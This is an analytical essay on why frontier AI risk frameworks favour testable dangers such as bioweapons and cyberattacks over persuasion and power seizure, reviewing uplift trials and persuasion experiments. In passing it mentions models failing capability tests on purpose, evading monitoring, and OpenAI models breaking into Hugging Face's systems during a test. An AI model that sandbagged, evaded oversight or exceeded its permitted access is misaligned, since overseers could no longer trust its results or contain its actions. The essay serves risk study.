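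Moskovitz also had a financial interest in Anthropic. He was a major investor in its first funding round in early 2021, around when Matheny and Buchanan joined the government. The Washington Examiner reports that his stake had grown to roughly $500 million by 2025, when he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He and Tuna have given away more than $4 billion, so profit is an unlikely motive for the grants. Still, a donor can be slow to see faults in a company he has backed, and the early overlap between investor, funder and officials was reason enough for suspicion.

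### Lists drawn up with other money

If Open Philanthropy's money produced the list, organisations that never depended on it should have different lists. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with Chinese state backing, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested models for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. These include all three familiar scenarios but not bias.

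This is good evidence that the list can persist without American philanthropy, but weaker evidence that the Chinese researchers reached it on their own. The laboratory had developed its framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose founder, Brian Tse, had been an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Western companies' frameworks had also been public for more than a year. The laboratory did depart from them on persuasion. Three months after OpenAI had stopped tracking that risk, the laboratory found that most models had reached its early-warning level for it.

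The Trump administration is a better test in one respect, because it had no wish to please this donor. David Sacks, its AI adviser, has repeatedly attacked effective altruists for their influence on Biden's policy. Yet the AI Action Plan of July 2025 told officials to evaluate advanced models for cyberattacks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The new government kept these two misuse scenarios but dropped bias. It did so partly because the renamed American institute kept agreements and methods from the Biden years. But officials dropped many other things they had inherited, so they must have thought these dangers were still worth testing for. Security agencies' long familiarity with weapons and hacking explains that better than grants do.

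By June 2026, cyberattacks were the only threat left in the order that defines which models the government watches. Listing a threat did not guarantee funding for it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the order does not explain how the agencies will find staff to test models after cuts that removed decades of cybersecurity expertise.

Companies with different customers listed different dangers. Cohere left out biological weapons and included discrimination, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had called warnings of an AI doomsday a distraction. NVIDIA kept the usual dangers and added discrimination and persuasion. Cohere signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and NVIDIA joined them later. Two companies are a small sample, but they suggest that a firm could write its own list if it had a business reason to, and that no funder or government prevented it.

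The weapons and cyber scenarios recur in these cases under donors and governments that have little else in common. Loss of control appears less consistently. The laboratory in Shanghai tests for several versions of it, but the Trump administration's definition and Cohere's list both leave it out. It is also the scenario that Open Philanthropy's grantees did most to develop, starting with ARC's replication test. Of the three scenarios, loss of control is the one that funding is most likely to have put on the agenda.

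Work on bias had wealthy funders too. In November 2023, the week of the Bletchley summit, ten foundations including Ford and MacArthur committed more than $200 million to work on AI in the public interest, with civil rights and workers among their priorities. That is about twice what CSET received in its first years, yet bias disappeared from most of the documents that followed. Funding alone was therefore not enough to keep a danger on the list. What the funders paid for may have mattered more. Open Philanthropy paid to train people who went on to test models inside companies and institutes and later wrote the thresholds.

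## Why risks that can be tested before release are favoured

A person whose job is to test AI models before release needs dangers that a test can detect. According to the legibility explanation, this practical need did much to decide which dangers companies and governments concentrate on. The argument has four steps:

1. To act on a risk, an institution needs a defined harm, a test for it, and a trigger, meaning a result that commits the institution to doing something.
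2. For some risks, testers can get all three by examining a model. For others, they would also have to study voters, markets or governments.
3. Institutions give tests, staff and rules to the risks that testers can find in the model.
4. The tests produce results, which make those risks look better established than the rest and attract still more work.

If this is right, a danger could come to dominate without being larger than the ones left out.

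The need for a harm, a test and a trigger applies mainly to safety frameworks. Companies act on other dangers without committing in advance to respond to a test result. For example, OpenAI's rules against political manipulation apply regardless of how a model scores on tests.

No danger comes from a model alone. A biological attack also takes an attacker, a laboratory and a pathogen, and testers assume all three. They could make similar assumptions about persuasion, such as a well-funded campaign and a close election, but these would be less reliable because voters might learn to distrust chatbots and the other side could use one too. A pathogen's biology stays the same however many people have a chatbot. This is roughly why Shevlane and colleagues left structural risks out of their 2023 list of capabilities to test.

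OpenAI's April 2025 revision is good evidence for the third step. The company stopped tracking nuclear weapons partly because it could not fully study them without classified information, though it also mentioned the difficulty of getting fissile material. It stopped tracking autonomous replication because the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". It did not argue in either case that the danger had shrunk.

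The hardest claim to prove is that testing a danger brings it more attention. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that test results give governments a shared reference point and can help build support for new rules. Tested dangers could plausibly gain attention this way, but a reassuring result should reduce concern. A danger that nobody tests can't get a reassuring result, so critics keep calling it speculative and those who take it seriously keep worrying.

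### Scott's forests

The political scientist James C. Scott gave the word "legibility" its present meaning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which describes how governments simplify a society so that they can count, tax and manage it. Surnames, standard weights and land registers all served this purpose.

Scott's opening example is German forestry in the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted to predict the revenue from a forest, so they measured the wood they could sell. Their tables left out the leaves that peasants fed to animals and the plants they used as medicine. Foresters then began planting forests to suit the tables, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. The first crop grew well, and it took about a century to become obvious that later crops were doing worse. Clearing away the undergrowth and dead wood had impoverished the soil, and a single species was more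 vulnerable to pests and storms.

Like the timber tables, a test score measures something real and useful but omits whatever the measurers were not looking for, and people start to organise their work around it. If a safety team hires virologists because it has virology tests, and the virologists write more virology tests, the team will get steadily better at virology but not at other subjects.

The analogy has limits. The foresters could eventually compare their predictions with the harvest, but nobody wants a real epidemic to show whether a test for bioweapons risk was accurate. Scott also argued that simplification led to disaster only when combined with other conditions, including a state powerful enough to impose its plans and a society too weak to resist. A company with a voluntary policy is far from having that kind of power. And Scott acknowledged that legibility can save lives. American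 health officials recognised Legionnaires' disease and AIDS early because hospitals reported cases in a standard form. Scott's account therefore gives a reason to worry about favouring measurable dangers only if nobody is watching what the measurements leave out.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI published its rules for choosing dangers in April 2025, and said that Meta's framework had partly informed them. To become a tracked category, which the company measures at every major release, a risk must be:

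- plausible, so that someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm
- measurable, with tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm"
- severe, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars
- net new, meaning that the outcome was not possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker with the tools of about 2021
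- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to stop it

These rules may change in the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026, but the company was still applying the framework's thresholds in September. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The table applies the criteria to three scenarios. In the third, a ruler who has lost an election uses AI to do the work of officials and police who would refuse to cooperate. Some of the answers are open to dispute.

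| Criterion | A novice makes a known biological weapon | A campaign uses chatbots to change millions of votes | A ruler uses AI to stay in power unlawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly, through questions and laboratory tasks | Yes, for changes of opinion after a conversation | Barely, since testing a model can't show how courts or soldiers would respond |
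| Severe | Yes | Only if the result leads to mass deaths or huge losses | Only if the ruler's later actions do |
| Net new | Yes, if a novice could not have done it with the tools of 2021 | In cost and scale | In needing fewer people to cooperate |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, because nobody can recall a pandemic | Yes for an election result, probably not for a slow change of opinion | Possibly, if nobody can remove the ruler |

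Only the biological scenario clearly passes. The other two have trouble with severity because OpenAI measures it in deaths, injuries and dollars. By that measure, a stolen election in which nobody dies would not count as severe by itself, though many people would call the end of a democracy severe. Judgments of severity therefore depend partly on legibility, because an institution has to choose units before it can say which harms are severe, and it will tend to choose units it knows how to count.

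If OpenAI changed its definition so that the unlawful seizure of a national government counted as severe, mass persuasion would have a good case for returning to the list. The ruler's scenario would still not qualify, because nobody has a test that closely tracks it. Researchers could usefully test whether a model obeys illegal orders, or how much of a ministry's work it can do, but neither result would show whether a coup would succeed.

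OpenAI doesn't apply its criteria equally strictly to every danger. It tracks AI self-improvement because faster research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which is much less specific than a path to thousands of deaths. Rapid self-improvement would arguably make every other danger harder to control, which could justify tracking it. But OpenAI could also have accepted hard-to-predict harm as a reason to track persuasion. The criteria help to explain the list, but so does OpenAI's judgement about how strictly to apply them.

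### From a score to a harm

Even when a danger can be tested before release, the test measures something other than the harm itself. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares a safety framework to a measurement model, which social scientists use to estimate things they can't observe directly. Just as a court might estimate the risk that someone will reoffend from past convictions and drug use, a company estimates the risk of catastrophe from test scores and red-teaming results. Such an estimate is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if different people using the same framework get the same answer. A set of exam questions can give reliable scores that are still poor evidence of whether anyone will die.

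A simple calculation shows how much is missing. For a given kind of attack, the expected number of extra deaths per year is:

N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

N is the number of attempts per year, p₁ the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help, p₀ the chance without it, and D the number of deaths from a successful attack. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. With one attempt a year, the model adds 200 expected deaths annually. With one attempt every 50 years, it adds four. An uplift trial gives the same result in both cases, because it can only estimate the difference between p₁ and p₀, using volunteers and harmless tasks. A biology benchmark is even less direct evidence, because it scores the model's answers to exam-style questions. The model might also increase N, if people who would once have given up decide to try.

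Companies seldom publish their full risk calculations. OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the document's risk tiers describe only what a model can do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI expects an attempt to cause such harm every year or every century, although this might matter more than the model's test score.

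Kasirzadeh also objected that frameworks examine one model at a time, although attackers could combine several models that had each passed their tests. AI could also contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, for example by setting off an arms race that ended in war. Anthropic's first policy, on which Kasirzadeh concentrated, covered only direct causes and so would leave out such a war. Kasirzadeh suggested simulating how models interact and mapping longer causal chains, but doubted that anyone could predict such effects far ahead. That doubt is also the companies' best excuse for leaving out indirect harm, because a test for it would be very hard to write.

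Barnett and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about loss of control. They were more worried that tests would miss a model's abilities. A model that fails a task might succeed with better tools or instructions. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model a better set-up, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them after several attempts.

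OpenAI has partly accepted this criticism. It says that any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities gives only a lower bound on them. Yet in its 2026 document it also says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, though passing them doesn't prove that a model has reached it. OpenAI is drawing a conclusion from failure, whereas Barnett and Thiergart would trust only a pass. The two positions are compatible if the test is much easier than the real task and the testers have tried hard to help the model. A model that can't answer textbook questions about a virus, even with good tools, probably can't guide someone through making it. This reasoning no longer applies once models pass the easy tests, as Anthropic's have in biology.

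Loss of control is even harder to test for before release. Barnett and Thiergart noted that a misaligned model might recognise a test of its hacking ability and fail it on purpose. It might also have abilities that its testers never discover.

### Persuasion, which researchers can measure

Persuasion is a fairer test of this explanation than most risks, because measuring it takes few resources and does little harm. Researchers ask people for their views, let them talk to a model and then ask again.

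In June 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers who had strong incentives to win. Across nearly 20,000 conversations about policy issues (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*), the AI systems moved people's views about 5 points further than the experts did. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. The donations matter because people gave away real money, whereas they can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without meaning much by it.

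Earlier results were less striking. Tadepalli describes an analysis that pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI about as persuasive as people on average. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. In another study, AI systems talked to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

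Tadepalli then looked for signs of this power outside research studies and reported finding none. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since a competent covert campaign would try to hide them. But eight days later, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reported a field experiment with a similar result. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

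| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of secret persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The secret effect was about a tenth of the open one and may have been zero. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, slightly more than the secret effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes differ.) Adjusting for people's earlier views would make the estimate more precise.

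Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's explanation is that a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. Most people ask about recipes or spreadsheets, and economic policy may rarely come up. Survey experiments, which assign people to a persuasive conversation, therefore probably overstate the danger to democracy. This seems right for the situation they studied, but it is less reassuring about people who go to a chatbot for political advice, or about a single official whom an attacker has a particular reason to persuade. If the shift of one percentage point is real, it would amount to a million people in an electorate of 100 million, more than enough to decide a close election.

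A high score on these persuasion tests may not be a bad sign. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgement by deceiving them. Counting how many people change their minds doesn't distinguish the two, so a limit on persuasiveness could penalise a model for explaining the evidence well.

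The gap between the experiments shows how large the validity problem can be. Biology tests, however, may not exaggerate by the same factor of ten. The secret chatbot had little effect because its users weren't looking for political argument, whereas someone who wants to make a weapon would ask for help, follow the advice and come back with more questions. If biology tests overstate the danger, it will be for other reasons, such as the difficulty of laboratory work.

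### What the persuasion case does to the explanation

OpenAI tracked persuasion for sixteen months and then stopped, although researchers can measure it better than they can measure loss of control. This is a serious problem for the view that ease of testing alone explains which risks are favoured. OpenAI said that persuasion risks didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It didn't say that persuasion was hard to measure. The decision can't have been based on the two big experiments of 2026, which came more than a year later.

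A supporter of the legibility explanation could reasonably reply that persuasion had a test but lacked a defined harm and a trigger. Nobody knows how many points of opinion change should stop a release, and the answer might differ between a campaign for vaccination and a campaign for war. But this reply makes the explanation harder to refute, because for any risk a company has dropped, one can nearly always find a requirement it didn't meet.

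Comparing persuasion with loss of control is a better check. OpenAI's 2026 document sets out three tiers for loss of control and describes most of them as exploratory. A model reaches the highest tier partly by being so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" that it is evading control. OpenAI therefore made the failure of its own measurements part of the definition, and it could have written something for persuasion too. Google DeepMind (2025) did so when it added harmful manipulation to its framework.

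Whether a risk can be tested before release explains some of the list well. It fits the demotion of nuclear weapons and autonomous replication, and the absence of unlawful seizures of power from OpenAI's tracked categories. It doesn't explain why OpenAI kept trying to define loss of control but gave up on persuasion. The most likely reason is that people at the company thought loss of control could be far worse. If so, OpenAI chose which dangers to try to make measurable based on how severe it believed they were.

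Law can override both considerations. OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 as one of the four categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. The other three categories have detailed tiers, but manipulation has only a short paragraph, in which OpenAI describes the work as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may suit the risk better than testing before it. The field experiment supports this view, since the chatbot's influence depended on how people used it from day to day. The framework does not specify which monitoring results would lead OpenAI to restrict or withdraw a model.

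### Is this just a sensible division of labour?

There is a good defence of favouring risks that companies can test before release. A company has access to its unreleased models that nobody else has, and testing them can prevent harm. Testing first matters most when a release can't be undone, as when a company publishes a model's weights. Historians and election officials know more than machine-learning engineers about how democracies fail. On this view, companies should test for the risks they can find in a model and leave the rest to people with other expertise.

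Research on persuasion gives the defence some support. A government institute helped run the contest with debaters, and outside researchers built their own chatbot for the eight-week experiment. Neither group needed OpenAI to list persuasion as a tracked category. Some of the most informative studies came out after OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, which suggests that a company's list doesn't control everyone's attention.

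A company's list of tracked risks determines which tests it runs, and it also influences what senior people spend their time on. OpenAI's framework requires a report on the tracked categories before each covered release. A group of senior staff reviews the report, a board committee oversees the decisions, and the company publishes results for major releases. Employees who worry about an untracked danger can still raise it, but they have no threshold to cite, and no regular report has to cover it. The gap between tracked and untracked risks widens when laws require companies to follow their published frameworks.

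When OpenAI's revision came out, some specialists praised its clearer categories while others had concerns about the changes (Fortune, 2025). In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that persuasion needs a response from society but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". This objection is strong where outsiders lack the necessary data. Academics can build a chatbot and recruit 3,160 people to test it, but they can't search the conversations of hundreds of millions of users for a coordinated campaign. If monitoring after release is the right tool for manipulation, the company has to do much of that monitoring itself.

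OpenAI has shown that it can attach firm rules to monitoring. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, it began scanning training runs and tests in which its more capable models use tools. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An influence campaign is harder to recognise than a break-in, and staff would need far longer than half an hour to assess one. But a company could still decide in advance how many linked accounts, or how large an audience, would make it act.

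## Experiments on AI help with biological weapons

Companies and governments had little experimental evidence when they put biological weapons near the top of their lists of AI threats in 2023. Researchers have since run several controlled trials and written much harder tests of what models know. If that ranking was justified, these results should show AI giving untrained people help they can use in the laboratory.

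### Four early studies

In 2023, students with no scientific training at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help someone cause a pandemic. Emily Soice and colleagues reported that the chatbots named four possible pathogens and gave general advice on obtaining them. Nobody tried the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise couldn't show whether the students learned anything they wouldn't have found without the chatbots.

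Later that year a group that included researchers from SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, studied an open model, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Seventeen people asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain a pandemic influenza virus. The standard version mostly refused. The other, which the researchers had retrained to stop refusing, gave some participants nearly all the information the researchers considered essential. The study showed how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards, but it again lacked a comparison group that used only the internet. Critics had good reason to object when policy papers cited these two studies as evidence of uplift.

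RAND and OpenAI published studies in January 2024 that included a comparison group with internet access but no chatbot. In RAND's study, twelve teams of three spent several weeks planning attacks for fictional scenarios, some using only the internet and others also using one of two chatbots. Specialists rated how workable the plans were. Teams with one chatbot did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plans generally had serious flaws. The chatbots refused some requests, and a modest benefit would have been hard to detect with only twelve teams.

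OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of a biological attack. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI judged that neither difference was statistically significant, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that its correction for multiple comparisons was too strict.

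The studies with a proper comparison found much less benefit from AI than those without one. But all four studies dealt with plans and information, and none required participants to make anything in a laboratory.

### A test that defeats most virologists

By early 2025 models were close to full marks on most published biology tests, so those tests could no longer show further progress. In April SecureBio and its partners published a harder one, the Virology Capabilities Test, with 322 questions chosen so that people can't simply look up the answers. The questions are mostly about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment, and they often include a picture. To get a question right, a person or model has to pick out every true statement from a list.

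Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, better than 94% of them. This was surprising because many of the questions were meant to test tacit knowledge. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, one of the test's authors, suggested that people may call this knowledge "tacit" only because they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience, whereas a model can. If he is right, a model can give some of the advice an experienced colleague would give about a failed experiment.

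### Why Anthropic tightened its safeguards

A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter safeguards of its third safety level. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards before it had a model that needed them. They are meant to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal.

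Part of the evidence came from a small trial, which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, summarised in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. That was about two and a half times as high, well short of the fivefold improvement that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. Anthropic acted anyway because, as it later put it, its tests meant it could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift for people with basic scientific training.

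The following month, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examined this reasoning in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They noted that a fivefold improvement on 25% would be 125%, and that Anthropic hadn't explained whether its scale went that high. Anthropic hadn't published the rubric either. Some secrecy is sensible in this field, but knowing the scale's range wouldn't help a terrorist.

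Ho and Berg looked at eight companies, four of which (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing to show whether they tested for biological risk. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. None of the companies' evaluations fully addressed the sceptics' main objections, which are that making a weapon takes physical skill and that a well-equipped laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

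Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified, because nobody could rule the danger out. They also pointed out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since finding a danger creates work and delay. This complicates the theory that companies exaggerate such dangers to advertise their products. A company might well like the general warning and still not want to find that its next release needs expensive protection.

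### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a physical trial of the kind Ho and Berg had said was probably necessary. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it with 153 people who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were probably better prepared than a random member of the public. Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

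All participants first had four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants received safety training but no scientific instruction. They were given goals, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest themselves. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

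Three core tasks stood in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
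| Grew human cells successfully | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 1.25 |
| Grew cells, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all five tasks combined | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

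They therefore combined all five tasks, including a preliminary exercise and a final measurement, in a statistical model. It estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task and an 85% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Some other measures also favored the AI group, which grew cells successfully about six days sooner. A larger share of that group also reached 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Together, the results suggest that AI gave some help, probably not a great deal, but the trial was too small to measure how much.

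Specialists had expected more participants to finish. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though 17 people is a small sample.

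The trial differed from a real attack in ways that could have biased its results in either direction. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials without arousing suspicion or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, could work only during sessions, and presumably cared less about succeeding than a committed attacker would. The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

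### Why good answers can fail in the laboratory

Novices using models of about the same age did far better on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people eight sets of biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. (The paper's headline claim that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate is really an odds ratio, which overstates the gap between those two percentages.)

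On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. These scores seem like weaker evidence of danger when compared with Active Site's laboratory results. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the laboratory work required several things that the test questions did not.

Experts write test questions and include the relevant details. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells has to decide which details matter, describe them and notice if the AI's answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, and novices with AI scored 25%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined one. Using AI more doesn't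 seem to help, since the heaviest users did no better at growing cells.

Some of the work is also easier to show than to describe, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Help with an easier task adds little to the share of people who complete all three tasks if a harder one still stops nearly everyone. Suppose AI helped only with growing cells, by the amount in the table, and made no difference to the other two tasks. If success on each task was independent, the share of people who completed all three would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%. That is roughly one more person in a group of 77, a difference that no trial of this size could distinguish from luck.

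In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with AI did no better than people without it on a long virology task for which everyone received the main scientific paper they needed. Much of AI's benefit on other tasks may therefore have come from helping people find the right information. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

### What a 2025 result says about newer models

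One of the authors of Active Site's trial wrote for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. People were already using better models when the results appeared in February 2026. Whether the weak result still holds for those models depends on why the novices failed. A more knowledgeable chatbot would change little if they lacked physical skill, but progress in AI would solve the problem if they failed because of bad advice.

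A later analysis suggests that bad advice mattered more than it had seemed. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having asked for the right ones, but many had asked for several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people completed the task, so as many as 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded.

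A model could choose the materials on a computer, but the models of mid-2025 often got this wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If good advice had led all 60 people to the right approach, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right approach despite poor advice were likely to be more careful than the others and might also have done better in the lab. The calculation also covers only one of the three core tasks.

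Test scores have kept rising. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, beating every specialist who had taken it, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) found that many test tasks no longer provide useful information, but that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that specialists think matter most for real risks.

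Researchers have also begun to test agents, which can run software and search the web on their own. This matters because specialised programs for designing proteins have until now required training to use. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents. Many chose a suitable program for a given function about 80% of the time, but did worse when the question described a realistic project. Most could run the programs, though not reliably, and they often failed because of ordinary data-handling mistakes. Giving them more biological information didn't consistently help.

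GPT-5.5 also did well on SecureBio's agent tasks, though no better than other leading models. It refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. It sometimes output a refusal and then completed part of the task anyway, so counting refusals may make a model look safer than it is.

None of this replaces a new laboratory trial, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. Active Site's trial began almost exactly two years after Dario Amodei gave the Senate his forecast of two to three years, and most of its participants still lacked much of what they needed. The evidence for July 2026, the end of his forecast period, is indirect. It suggests that models had become more helpful but doesn't show by how much.

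The 2025 trial measured how novices do without AI, which specialists had disagreed about widely, so it will still be useful as a baseline when someone repeats it. After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of a group using AI to finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had badly overestimated AI's help the first time, and they may now be overcorrecting.

### Which attackers to test

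Nearly all of this research is about novices, but most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers. A disgruntled virologist is more likely to succeed with a good chatbot than an amateur is, because the virologist can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Some evidence supports this. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, GPT-4 helped biologists more than students. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, biologists with doctorates scored 64% on a planning exercise with AI and 37% with the internet alone, although even their best plans were not fully workable.

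Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of experts in a laboratory. The METR article gives practical reasons for this. Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the task is new research, and the work is more dangerous. Legibility seems to influence the choice of attacker within the biology scenario. Novices may have become the standard attacker partly because researchers can recruit enough of them for a trial, as they did with 153 people in Boston.

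Some tests don't specify an attacker. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should decide in advance whose skills, money and time they are modelling, since otherwise nobody can tell what a result means. A score may be reassuring about a lone amateur but not about a government laboratory. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states' weapons programmes. The company added that ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

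Researchers also disagree about novices. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological harm requires only basic laboratory skills, so it is unwise to count on attackers' inexperience. In support of this, more than half of Active Site's internet group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks without a teacher. But fewer than one in fourteen completed all three tasks.

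### Acting before there is proof

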